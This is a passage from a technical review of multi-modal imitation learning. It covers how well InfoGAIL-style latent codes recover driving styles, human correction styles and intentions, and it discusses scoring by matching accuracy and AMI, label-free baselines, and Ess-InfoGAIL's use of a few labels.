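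3. Match code values to labels, because the numbering of the codes is arbitrary.
4. Score the agreement.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and report the average and the spread instead of the best run.
6. Score two other methods on the same demonstrations: a simple clustering method such as k-means, and a classifier trained on labels.

If k-means does as well as Q, the demonstrations were easy to separate and grouping them didn't require adversarial training. The classifier's accuracy is a practical upper limit for Q. If the classifier also makes many mistakes, the recordings may not contain enough evidence for Q to do better.

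### Accuracy after matching

Accuracy after matching is the share of demonstrations with the right code under the best one-to-one pairing of codes and labels. Gagolewski (2022), in *Normalised Clustering Accuracy*, gives an example that shows why the pairing needs care. In terms of codes and labels, it is:

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label A | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Label B | 21 | 40 | 39 |
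| Label C | 39 | 39 | 22 |

If we match labels to codes starting with the largest number, A goes with code 1, then B with code 2, which leaves C with code 3. This gives 112 correct out of 300, or 37%. Pairing B with code 3 and C with code 2 instead gives 128, or 43%. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best pairing without trying them all, which is useful because ten codes and ten labels can be paired in 3.6 million ways.

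Choosing the pairing of codes and labels that gives the highest accuracy makes uninformative codes look better than they are. If a coin toss assigns one of two code values to each of ten demonstrations, the accuracy after matching averages 62%, not 50%. One remedy is to choose the pairing on some of the labelled demonstrations and measure accuracy on the rest.

Unequal groups cause a larger distortion. Suppose 90 of 100 held-out demonstrations pass on the left and 10 on the right:

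| Codes | Left passes (code 1 / code 2) | Right passes (code 1 / code 2) | Accuracy | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same code for everything | 90 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Code 2 includes every right pass | 70 / 20 | 0 / 10 | 80% | 0.28 |

Giving every demonstration the same code has the higher accuracy, although such a code contains no information about the passing side.

### Adjusted mutual information

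Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects this. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, start from the mutual information between the codes, c, and the labels, y, and subtract the amount that chance alone would produce:

$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I(c;y) - \mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac12[H(c)+H(y)] - \mathbb{E}[I]}.$$

The chance level, E[I], is the average mutual information over all ways of shuffling the codes among the demonstrations while keeping the group sizes fixed. Vinh and colleagues derived an exact formula for it, so it can be computed without shuffling. AMI is 1 for identical groupings, averages 0 for random ones, and can be slightly negative.

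In the second row of the passing example, the mutual information is 0.194 bits and the chance level is 0.008 bits. The codes have an entropy of 0.881 bits and the labels 0.469 bits, for an average of 0.675 bits. The AMI is therefore (0.194 − 0.008)/(0.675 − 0.008) = 0.28.

The correction matters most when there are many codes and few demonstrations. If each of 30 demonstrations has its own code, the code always determines the label, so the mutual information is at its maximum. Any shuffling would give the same value, so the AMI is 0. Vinh and colleagues found that without the correction, random groupings score higher as the number of groups rises.

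Adjusted mutual information (AMI) needs no matching step because renumbering the codes doesn't change it. For the same reason, it doesn't show which code a user should choose for a left pass, so it is useful to report it alongside accuracy. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) similarly uses two other scores that need no matching to check the accuracy it computes after Hungarian matching.

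Papers should also state which version of AMI they use. Vinh and colleagues give alternatives that replace the average entropy in the denominator with the geometric mean or the larger of the two entropies. In the passing example, the score is 0.28 with the average, 0.29 with the geometric mean and 0.21 with the larger entropy. Gagolewski's measure is another option. It averages the accuracy over labels, so that rare labels count as much as common ones, then rescales the result so that an even spread over the codes scores 0. It gives 0 for the single code and 0.78 for the code that includes every right pass. The second score is much higher than the AMI because Gagolewski's measure puts less weight on the 20 left passes under code 2.

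### Burn-InfoGAIL

In *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning*, Kuefler and Kochenderfer (2017) used AMI to test whether codes captured driving style. They wanted a policy that could take over from a recorded driver mid-drive. InfoGAIL is poorly suited to this because it draws its code at random, so a rollout that begins at a fast driver's speed might receive a slow driver's code.

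Their method, Burn-InfoGAIL, infers the code from a short recorded stretch of driving, the "burn-in demonstration":

1. Take a five-second recording, which has 50 steps.
2. Run Q on each state-action pair, and choose the code it predicts most often.
3. Let the policy continue from the end of the recording, with that code fixed.
4. Train the discriminator to separate the policy's driving from the recorded driving, as in InfoGAIL.
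5. Train Q to recover the chosen code from the policy's driving.

Q therefore both assigns the codes and tries to predict them. To stop it from assigning the same code every time, Kuefler and Kochenderfer add a term for the entropy of the codes. The part of the objective that concerns the codes is

$$\mathbb{E}[\log Q(c|s,a)] + \beta\,H(\bar Q),$$

where Q̄ is the average of Q's predictions over all recordings and β is the entropy weight. In InfoGAIL, the code prior fixes this entropy, but here it depends on Q.

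**The drivers.** The recordings came from a simulated oval track where rules controlled every car. Morton and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior*, had introduced the task with four types of driver:

| Type | Desired speed | Minimum gap | Time gap to the car ahead | Maximum acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 10 m/s | 5 m | 1.75 s | 1 m/s² |
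| Tailgater | 15 m/s | 1 m | 0.25 s | 1 m/s² |
| Speeder | 30 m/s | 5 m | 1.75 s | 5 m/s² |
| Aggressive | 30 m/s | 1 m | 0.25 s | 5 m/s² |

Each car's desired speed also varied randomly around the value for its type. Kuefler and Kochenderfer used 960 five-second recordings for training and 480 for validation. Their code had four values.

The researchers compared Burn-InfoGAIL with InfoGAIL, k-means, an SVM trained on labels, and a variational autoencoder (VAE). The VAE compresses each recording into a code, from which another network reproduces the driver's actions. Each code is a point on a plane, so a separate method has to group the points. The last column of the table converts AMI into approximate bits, assuming all codes and driver types are equally common. Under that assumption, the driver type itself carries 2 bits.

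| Method | Uses labels? | Validation AMI | Information about driver type |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | No | 0.0 | 0 bits |
| InfoGAIL | No | 0.16 | 0.32 bits |
| VAE, then k-means | No | 0.24 | 0.48 bits |
| Burn-InfoGAIL | No | 0.38 | 0.76 bits |
| VAE, then SVM | Yes | 0.22 | 0.44 bits |
| SVM | Yes | 0.95 | 1.90 bits |

Inferring the code from the recording more than doubled InfoGAIL's score. But the SVM's score of 0.95 shows that the recordings contain nearly all the information needed to identify the driver type, so Burn-InfoGAIL's errors were mostly avoidable. The VAE's codes apparently lack much of this information, since an SVM trained on labels did no better with them than k-means did. K-means therefore probably didn't cause the VAE's low score.

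A score of 0.38 is also lower than it may sound, because a method could score higher without distinguishing an aggressive driver from a speeder. If it separated the two fast types from the two slow ones perfectly, then split each pair at random between two of the four codes, it would provide 1 bit of information about driver type and have an AMI of about 0.5.

Burn-InfoGAIL's rollouts suggest a partial separation of this kind. One code produced faster driving with more lane changes, another produced slower driving, and the other two mostly fell in between. This is consistent with the codes capturing the difference between aggressive and passive drivers better than finer differences.

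The validation score may also be better than someone without labels could expect. Kuefler and Kochenderfer trained ten models for each setting in their entropy experiment, then applied the one with the highest AMI to the validation data. Choosing that model required the labels. They report one validation score per method, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### Perfect prediction and no information

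In one experiment, Kuefler and Kochenderfer set the entropy weight to zero. Q learned to predict the code with 100% accuracy, but only because it assigned the same code to every driver, so its AMI with the driver types was 0.

The quantity that collapsed was the entropy of the codes, H(c), which fell from a possible 2 bits to 0. The table compares this outcome with a hypothetical code whose four values are equally common and that Q predicts correctly 90% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other values:

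| | Four equally common codes | One code for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Q on rollouts | 90% | 100% |
| Entropy of the code, H(c) | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Uncertainty after seeing the behaviour, H(c\|b) | 0.63 bits | 0 bits |
| Mutual information | 1.37 bits | 0 bits |

Predictor accuracy reflects only the uncertainty about the code that remains after seeing the behaviour, so high accuracy means little if the code was never uncertain. Without the entropy term, the collapse raises the code part of the objective from −0.63 bits to 0, even though the codes then carry no information about the behaviour. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal warned of this collapse in their criticism of *Directed-Info GAIL*.

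With the entropy weight at 500, the policy used all four codes about equally often, and accuracy and AMI both rose during training. In the hypothetical example, any weight above 0.31 would make four codes better than one. Early in training, however, behaviour does not yet depend on the code, so Q can do no better than a uniform guess, which scores −2 bits. Four codes are then better only if the weight exceeds 1. This may be one reason to use a larger weight than the final solution needs.

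The entropy term prevents the collapse but doesn't make the codes match the driver types. Four equal groups of randomly chosen recordings would also have an entropy of 2 bits, but their AMI with the driver types would be near 0.

Ordinary InfoGAIL can fail in a similar way even with a fixed code prior. The prior controls how often each code occurs in rollouts, but not how Q classifies demonstrations. If the behaviour under one code resembles no demonstration, Q may predict that code perfectly on rollouts yet never assign it to a demonstration. Counting how many held-out demonstrations Q assigns to each code reveals this failure without labels.

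### Testing the policy and the baseline

A good AMI shows that Q can classify demonstrations, but the policy may still drive badly. Kuefler and Kochenderfer also ran each policy for 30 seconds from 1,000 starting points and recorded the share of time steps with each kind of failure:

| Policy | Off the road | Collision | Driving backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-InfoGAIL | 7.4% | 6.1% | 0% |
| InfoGAIL | 3.3% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
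| GAIL | 16.5% | 5.9% | 17.7% |
| VAE | 75.6% | 2.1% | 0% |

The VAE's codes had a higher AMI than InfoGAIL's, but its policy spent three-quarters of the time off the road because it had learned from recordings alone and its errors compounded. Burn-InfoGAIL stayed closest to the recorded drivers' speed and position for most of the 30 seconds. Kuefler and Kochenderfer (2018) add in the published version of the paper that the scripted drivers almost never failed in any of these ways, so Burn-InfoGAIL was still far from matching them.

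Another test sets the code first and then labels the resulting rollouts. Hsiao, Kuo and Sun (2019), in *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors*, trained a VAE with a four-valued categorical code on demonstrations of a robot arm reaching for four targets. They then set the code to each value by hand and counted which target the arm reached. With one value, the arm reached a single target in 96 of 100 attempts and no target in the other four. With another, it reached a single target in all 100. Overall, 98% of attempts succeeded, compared with 33% for behavioural cloning without labels. The method performed about as well as a policy that received the true label as an input, which served as the upper bound.

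The baseline can change the conclusion too. K-means found nothing in the driving data, but it does much better on some other tasks. Mone and colleagues compared it with the InfoGAIL variant that uses a few labels, over five seeds and with the number of groups set correctly for both. They report the adjusted Rand index, which counts how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of demonstrations belongs together. Like AMI, it corrects for chance:

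| Simulated task | Labelled behaviours | k-means | InfoGAIL variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for a target | 6 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Push an object | 6 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Two-legged walker | 3 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two-legged "cheetah" | 3 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The InfoGAIL variant had a clear advantage only on the reaching task. On the hopper, k-means matched its perfect score without labels or a simulator. Both methods also depended on having the correct number of groups. With twelve groups instead of three, the hopper score fell to 0.13 for the variant and 0.41 for k-means.

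### What known labels leave out

In all these experiments, the labels came from scripted drivers, trained programs or manoeuvres that the researchers knew in advance, so the tests measure how well a method recovers known policies. The 81.9% accuracy that Li and colleagues report for passing also measures this, as does Longhini and colleagues' test on policies with one, two and four goals.

Scripted drivers are easier to classify than people because each follows one fixed rule, whereas a person may drive cautiously in the rain and aggressively when late. The test was also easier because Kuefler and Kochenderfer gave the code as many values as there were driver types and assumed that the types were equally common. In ordinary traffic, nobody knows how many driving styles there are or how common each one is.

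Even in a simulation, a label may describe a driver's settings better than its behaviour in a particular recording. Morton and Kochenderfer point out that an aggressive driver stuck behind a passive one drives far below its desired speed. They avoided this problem when examining their codes by filling the track with cars of a single type. This makes the codes easier to interpret but removes a difficulty that real traffic would present.

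Labels can also be too coarse. In Mone and colleagues' reaching task, the labels recorded only the six targets, but their method also separated two elbow positions for each target and lost points for finding this real difference. They report a normalised mutual information of 0.84, which is the mutual information divided by the average entropy of the labels and codes, with no correction for chance. If a method identifies all six targets perfectly and splits each group in half, the labels have an entropy of 2.58 bits and the codes 3.58 bits, so the highest possible score is 2.58/3.08 = 0.84.

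Agreement with labels does not distinguish a goal from a habit either. If every driver heading for exit A drives fast, a speed code and a goal code will have the same AMI. Telling them apart requires demonstrations in which speed and destination are not linked, or a change of environment, such as moving the barrier in PEMIRL's maze.

Real recordings usually lack labels for style or intention. In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues trained several driving policies on recordings of real motorway traffic, but for driving style they returned to the four scripted types on the oval track. Mone and colleagues say their results need a user study with real-world data, where differences may be subtler, and suggest comparing the groups with people's stated intentions.

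## Comparing the codes with what real people intended

A scripted driver's type is known, but there is no such record of what a person intended. A driver who brakes late at every bend may be trying to save time, but habit or a lack of skill could produce the same recording. Evidence of intention therefore has to come from outside the recordings.

### Four kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence that the codes capture intention would be agreement with goals set before the recording. Researchers can assign these goals, for example by asking for a fast drive or a smooth one, or ask people to report their own. They then train the model without the goals and compare them with the codes afterwards. However, a person asked to drive "aggressively" may exaggerate, and exaggerated styles are easier to separate than real ones.

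The goals people report depend on how well they know themselves. Schrum's doctoral thesis (2024) describes a study by Basu and colleagues in which people compared several styles of self-driving car, including one modelled on their own driving. More than half preferred a different style. How similar a style seemed to their own driving best predicted whether they preferred it, so many of them apparently misjudged how they drove.

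Stability is easier to measure. If the same driver receives similar codes on Monday and Friday, the codes probably don't just reflect the traffic on those days. But habits and skill levels are also stable, often more so than intentions. A driver who is late for work on Monday and out for pleasure on Saturday has two different intentions, and a code that never changed would miss the difference.

Predicting behaviour in a changed situation, like the maze with the moved barrier, can separate a goal from a habit if the two lead to different actions. If a driver always uses the right lane to reach exit A and roadworks close that lane, a goal code predicts that the driver will still leave at A, while a habit code predicts that they will stay on the right for as long as possible. On a new road with the same lanes, both codes would predict the same actions, so the test could not separate them. A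 wrong prediction is also hard to interpret, because the driver may have given up on A when the roadworks appeared.

Finally, demonstrators can watch the policy run with their own code and with other people's, and try to pick out their own. They may rely on one conspicuous feature, such as speed, or choose the version that flatters them most. Even accurate recognition doesn't show that the code captures an intention, since people can recognise their own handwriting without having meant to form the letters that way.

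### Taxi rules and table-tennis strokes

Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, give each demonstrator a personal code, called a personalised embedding. Unlike InfoGAIL, their method uses labels that identify who produced each demonstration. It learns each person's code together with the policy, which predicts each decision from the state and the code. Training includes a mutual information term.

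Training adjusts the codes themselves, so it could satisfy the information term by giving everyone the same code, as happened in Burn-InfoGAIL without its entropy term. Having to predict different people's decisions makes this less likely.

The data came from a simulated taxi problem in which the driver has to pick up a passenger in a city or a village. The city always has a passenger, but traffic can delay the taxi by up to an hour. The village has no traffic, but the wait for a passenger can last an hour, and the driver learns how long it is only on arrival. Participants wrote 98 decision trees for the driver to follow. The researchers discarded 28 that did not produce successful trips and generated trajectories from the other 70.

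| Method | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Full method with personal codes | 88.2% |
| Ordinary decision tree, with the learned codes as extra inputs | 87.9% |
| Ordinary decision tree, no codes | 74.9% |
| One neural network for everyone | 76.2% |
| InfoGAIL without a simulator | 75.5% |

The clearest comparison is between the two ordinary trees, which differ only in the codes. The codes add 13 percentage points. The result for InfoGAIL is less informative because the method was run without the simulator it needs.

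All the participants had the same goal, so the codes most likely capture strategy, such as a preference for waiting over sitting in traffic. But they could also merely identify each person, which would help to predict that person's decisions even if people with similar rules had very different codes. The participants wrote their rules before the trajectories existed, so the rules are an independent record of strategy that could have been compared directly with the codes. Paleja and colleagues report only the accuracy of the predicted decisions.

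In a smaller experiment by Paleja and colleagues, ten people guided a robot arm by hand to play four table-tennis strokes: push, topspin, slice and lob. Each person watched a video of the stroke before playing it, so the researchers could again have compared the codes with strategies assigned in advance. They do not report whether the codes grouped the 40 demonstrations by stroke, by player or by neither. Their method predicted the arm's main direction of movement, out of six categories, with 59.6% accuracy, compared with 36.7% for InfoGAIL.

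In *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022), 28 people showed a robot their preferred stroke and then rated its imitations. The method has no mutual information term. It describes a new stroke as a blend of strokes it has already learned, or adds a new one if no blend comes close. People rated it higher than a robot that learned each stroke from scratch, both for playing the ball and for matching their style. The style rating measures whether people recognised their own strategy, but it may not be independent of the other rating, because a stroke that returns the ball well may also look more like what the player had in mind.

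### Codes for how people correct a robot

MIND MELD, a method for learning from people's corrections, has the most extensive human data of any method with a mutual information term. Participants watch a recording of a simulated car heading for an orange ball and turn a steering wheel to show how the car should have steered. A route planner supplies the ideal correction at each moment. One network uses a person's code to predict the gap between their correction and the ideal one, and a second network estimates the code from the corrections and the predicted gap.

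The pilot study, *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021), fitted codes to 34 people. The main study, *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022), used 76 people to train the networks and another 42 to test them. The table shows how the codes correlate with other measures, with a dash where the paper gives no figure.

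| Measure | Pilot | Main study |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the wheel too far or not far enough | −0.69 | −0.47 |
| Correcting too late or too early | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Experience with video games | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Experience with real cars | −0.25 | – |
| Trust in automation | −0.06 | – |
| Five personality traits | −0.21 to 0.25 | – |

The researchers calculated the measures in the first two rows from the same corrections they used to fit the codes, so the high correlations there are not independent evidence. The other rows come from questionnaires. None of their correlations was significant in the pilot, but with 34 people a correlation must exceed about 0.34 in either direction to reach the usual 5% threshold. The correlation with video games was the same size in both studies but significant only in the larger one. It accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the codes and suggests that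 they partly reflect skill.

The codes can't represent different goals, because everyone was trying to get the car to the ball. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay acknowledge that they studied styles of correction rather than different solutions to a task, such as taking a scenic route instead of the fastest one.

Some evidence suggests that the codes carry over to a new situation. The 42 test participants taught the car a task similar but not identical to the recorded ones. With MIND MELD adjusting their corrections, the car finished an average of 20.4 units from the ball, compared with 24.8 when it learned from the raw corrections. Schrum then repeated the training using a randomly chosen stranger's code in place of each person's own, and the distance rose to 22.2. The right code therefore accounted for about 40% of the improvement. The rest came from adjustments that helped even with the wrong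 code, presumably because many people make similar mistakes.

A follow-up gives the best evidence about what these codes track. Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2023), in *Reciprocal MIND MELD*, had a robot coach the demonstrators, and Schrum's thesis describes the experiments in detail. In the first, 27 people went through the recorded drives four times. Between rounds, the robot gave one group useful advice, such as to turn the wheel a little less. It gave another group advice designed to make them worse, and gave the third group none. The researchers measured how far each person's code was from that of an ideal corrector:

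| Advice | Average movement towards the ideal code |
|---|---|
| Useful | 0.33 |
| Harmful | −0.30 |
| None | 0.01 |

The ball remained the goal throughout, so a code for the goal should not have changed. These codes changed with people's technique, which they were well suited to track because the training had deliberately tied them to the two steering measures. Skill and habit are harder to tell apart here. People who improved after three rounds of brief advice were evidently able to steer better, which suggests that their earlier steering reflected a habit or a misunderstanding of the task more than a lack of ability.

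MIND MELD assumes that a person's style stays constant, and the group without advice also provides a small test of this. The group's average hardly changed over the four rounds, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.2, and all the rounds took place in one session.

### Codes for driving style

*MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) fitted codes to people's driving in a simulator that moves like a car. Thirty people provided training data by driving for ten minutes on a two-lane highway as they would in their own vehicle, and another 24 tested the result. Each code consists of three numbers. Besides the information term, training includes a network that uses each person's code to predict their questionnaire answers about how aggressively they drive. As a result, aggression increases along one direction in the space of codes.

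A test driver's position in that direction had a correlation of 0.92 with the questionnaire score. Training had arranged the codes by that score, so the high correlation is much less impressive than it looks. The correlation with average speed, 0.49, is more useful because it connects what people said about themselves with how they drove. The questionnaire came before the drive but asked about general habits, not the aim of that particular drive, so the code tracks a self-described habit.

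The study also tested whether drivers could recognise their own code. Each driver rode in four automated versions of the car: one with their own code, one shifted towards aggression, one shifted towards caution, and one shifted sideways, which changed other aspects of the driving but not aggression. Drivers rated the aggressive and cautious versions as clearly different from their own. They rated the sideways version about as close to their own level of aggression as the version with their own code. The ratings therefore confirm the aggression dimension of the code but do not show that drivers could recognise the rest of it.

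Four of the 30 training drivers were professionals. Each drove in their own way, then aggressively and cautiously on request. Because the same person produced all three styles, comparing them with the codes could have tested whether the codes match what drivers intended, but the paper does not make this comparison.

In Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, the questionnaire has a larger role. Thirty people described their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving, then drove through 20 simulated scenarios, including overtaking and merging. One network turns the written profile into a code, and another turns a stretch of driving into a code of the same kind. Training brings the two together for the same driver and pushes them apart for different drivers. The loss for this, called InfoNCE, is the average of −log Q(driver | driving), where Q estimates who is at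 the wheel. With M equally common drivers,

$$I(\text{driver};\text{driving}) \;\ge\; \log_2 M - \text{loss in bits}.$$

This is Barber and Agakov's bound again, with the driver's identity in place of the latent code. With 25 drivers in the training data, it can reach at most 4.64 bits. A high value shows that drivers can be identified from their driving, but their habits would identify them at least as well as their intentions.

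The training aimed to make the driving match the profile for those 25 people, so a match is not independent evidence. The training left out five other drivers, who allow a fairer but small test. Wang and colleagues report from user studies that the resulting driving is recognisable as each person's own. Their training also deliberately makes drivers with dissimilar codes behave differently, which may make the styles easier to recognise than they are on the road.

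The code represents the driver's long-term habits. The system gets the driver's current intention from a separate spoken or written instruction, such as "I'm late for work", rather than from the code.

### Skill as a rival explanation

Differences that look like intentions in human demonstrations may only be differences in ability. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that everyone is attempting the same policy with varying success. Their method estimates each person's expertise in each state, without labels, and gives more weight to the better demonstrations. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, including human demonstrations on robot arms and in chess.

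The result shows that skill explains enough of the variation to be worth modelling, but it does not rule out different strategies. A model with only one policy can rate someone who uses an unusual but effective strategy as a poor performer. A model with a latent code can instead encode clumsiness as a strategy. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also estimates expertise without labels, but it needs a person to answer a few questions to identify its clusters.

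Recent robotics papers often attribute variety in the data to people's intentions without measuring those intentions. *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025) attributes the several valid actions in its data to the robot operators' different preferences. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) distinguishes different goals from different paths to one goal, but its measure of variety cannot separate them. It sorts states and actions into ten clusters each and checks how often similar states lead to similar actions, so different goals, different paths or unsteady control of the robot could all lower the score. The survey *Physical AI* recommends judging policies by their success and consistency on each strategy, which requires knowing the strategies beforehand.

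### An experiment that would test intention

None of these studies compared the learned codes with intentions that people stated before their demonstrations. Such an experiment is feasible with existing simulators. For example, 40 people could each make four drives on one day and four a week later, between two points connected by both a motorway and a side road.

Before each drive, the computer would choose at random whether to pay the driver for arriving early or for giving a smooth ride. Payment gives drivers a real reason to pursue the goal, so they have less need to pretend. Drivers would also write down their aim and intended route. The program would then learn a two-valued code from the recordings, without using the payments, the statements or the drivers' names.

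Each person has to drive with both goals. If half the drivers always hurried and the other half never did, a code for goals would be indistinguishable from a code for habits. With both goals equally common for every driver, the ideal results are different:

| What the code tracks | Information about the goal | Information about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| The goal of each drive | 1 bit | 0 bits |
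| A habit that half the drivers have | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| A level of skill that half the drivers have | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The researchers could shuffle the goals among each person's own drives and recalculate the score to find out how much agreement would arise by chance. A separate driving test with the same instructions for everyone would measure skill. Coaching should change a code that represents skill but not one that represents a goal.

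Distinguishing strategy from goal needs a further test, because nearly all drivers in a hurry may choose the motorway, and a code for the route would then also match their goal. On a few extra drives, the researchers could close the motorway after the driver had written down an aim. With every driver on the side road, a route code would group the drives together, while a goal code should still separate hurried drives from smooth ones.

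For the recognition test, each driver would compare a rollout under their own code with one under the other code. Both would have the same average speed, so that drivers could not identify their own code by speed alone. The written aims would help explain any disagreements. If someone was paid to drive smoothly but wrote that they just wanted to get home, it might be correct to group their drive with the hurried ones.

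## Using a small number of labels to fix what the codes mean

Held-out labels can reveal that a code has captured the wrong difference between demonstrations, but correcting it requires training on some of the labels. A few may be enough, because they are only needed to distinguish between ways of dividing the data that otherwise score equally well.

When drivers leave by exit A or B, fast or slowly, a two-valued code could divide the drives by goal, by speed or by the mixed rule. More unlabelled recordings in the same proportions would not help choose between these divisions. If someone labels one fast drive and one slow drive to exit A as "A", only the goal code fits, because the speed code and the mixed code would each separate the two drives. Which drives have labels matters as much as how many. A hundred labels on fast drives to A and slow drives to B would rule out the mixed code, but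 both the speed code and the goal code would still fit.

Using a few labels also relies on how the network generalises. If five left passes and five right passes among InfoGAIL's 80 demonstrations had labels, about 10²⁰ ways of dividing the demonstrations evenly between two codes would still agree with all ten labels. Training avoids most of these because a network that has learned the labelled examples tends to treat similar demonstrations alike.

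### How Ess-InfoGAIL uses labels

In *Ess-InfoGAIL*, Fu and colleagues give the policy two codes. The categorical code, c, has one value for each labelled behaviour. The continuous code, ε, has no labels and can represent variation within a behaviour. For example, in a task with circular paths, it came to control the size of the circle.

The code predictor for c, Q, learns from the labelled demonstrations and then rewards the policy:

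$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}[\log Q(y|s,a)]}_{\text{trains } Q} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{rollouts}}[\log Q(c|s,a)]}_{\text{rewards the policy}},$$

where y is the label. In InfoGAIL, Q learns only from rollouts. Here, the labels determine what Q recognises. Suppose Q gives "left" a probability of 0.9 on left passes and 0.1 on right passes. A policy that consistently passes on the right under the "left" code earns 3.17 bits less per step, before weighting, than one that passes on the left. InfoGAIL's Q would simply have learned the swapped meaning.

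**Learning the code prior.** Equally likely codes can make rare behaviour too common, as in the earlier example with a 90/10 split. Fu and colleagues therefore adjust the code probabilities, p₁ to p_K, during training. The difficulty is that drawing a category is a jump from one value to another, which has no useful gradient. Gumbel-Softmax sampling replaces the jump with a smooth approximation:

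1. Draw a random number gᵢ for each category from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and add it to ln pᵢ. The category with the largest sum is then an exact draw from the probabilities.
2. Instead of taking only the largest, turn the sums into shares that add up to 1:

$$c_i = \frac{e^{(\ln p_i + g_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(\ln p_j + g_j)/T}}.$$

The temperature, T, controls how close the result is to a single category. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and random numbers of 0.2 and 1.5, the first category's share is 0.71 at T = 1 and 0.9999 at T = 0.1. Since the shares change smoothly with the probabilities, training can use gradients to adjust the probabilities. If jumps are too common in the rollouts, the discriminator penalises them, and lowering the probability of the "jump" code reduces the penalty.

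**Sharpening Q on unlabelled demonstrations.** A further term, from a clustering method called regularised information maximisation, uses the recordings without labels:

$$-\frac1N\sum_i H\big(Q(\cdot|s_i,a_i)\big) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar Q\,\|\,p(c)\big) \;-\; R.$$

The first part rewards confident predictions. For example, changing the prediction for a state-action pair from 60/40 to 95/5 lowers its entropy from 0.97 to 0.29 bits. Rewarding confidence pushes the boundaries between categories into regions with little data. The second part keeps Q's average prediction, Q̄, close to the learned prior, so that Q cannot become confident by putting everything in one category. R penalises overly complex networks.

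The second part protects rare behaviour only weakly, so the labels have to provide most of the protection. The penalty for ignoring a category is 0.15 bits if it makes up 10% of the data, and 0.015 bits if it makes up 1%. Sharpening can also make Q's predictions overconfident. When a car approaches a slower one, an even split between "left" and "right" may be the correct prediction, but the term favours putting more probability on one of them.

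### The experiments

Fu and colleagues trained a separate expert for each behaviour and mixed the recordings in unequal amounts. In one task, a point followed four kinds of path on a plane. In two others, one arm reached for six targets and another pushed an object to six positions, with the target removed from the state. In the last two, a two-legged walker and a humanoid ran forwards, ran backwards or balanced. The most common behaviour was 20 times as frequent as the rarest in the point task and 100 times as frequent in the others. They labelled 0.5% of the data for reaching, 2% for the humanoid and 1% for the other tasks.

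A separately trained classifier sorted the rollouts by behaviour. The table gives the normalised mutual information between these behaviours and the codes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Labels | Plane | Reach | Push | Walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | None | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| InfoGAIL | None | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Elastic-InfoGAIL | None | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
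| ACGAIL | All | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, no Gumbel-Softmax | 0.5–2% | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, no sharpening term | 0.5–2% | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | 0.5–2% | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Most of the improvement appears to come from the labels. Elastic-InfoGAIL learns its code prior but uses no labels, and it scores 0.57 on average, the same as InfoGAIL. The full method averages 0.79. Removing either Gumbel-Softmax or the sharpening term lowers that by only 0.04 to 0.05, although no test removed both.

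ACGAIL's result does not show that labelling everything is worse than labelling a little, because its classifier trained on the unequal data while Ess-InfoGAIL's labelled set contained the same amount of each behaviour. Fu and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference in results. Giving rare labels more weight might have closed the gap. Building a balanced labelled set also requires finding enough examples of each rare behaviour.

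A small dataset would need a larger percentage of its demonstrations labelled. In the reaching task, 0.1% of the data is two episodes per target, so 0.5% is ten per target, or 60 in all. With those 60 labelled, Q identified the target with nearly 92% accuracy. For InfoGAIL's 80 overtaking demonstrations, 0.5% would be less than half a demonstration.

Scores fell gradually as the reaching task got harder. When the most common target went from 20 to 200 times as frequent as the rarest, Ess-InfoGAIL's score fell from 0.70 to 0.63 and InfoGAIL's from 0.33 to 0.29. Increasing the number of targets from two to twelve lowered Ess-InfoGAIL's score from 0.71 to 0.61. At the greatest imbalance, the rarest targets had only about two unlabelled episodes each, so the policy may have learned them mainly from labelled episodes.

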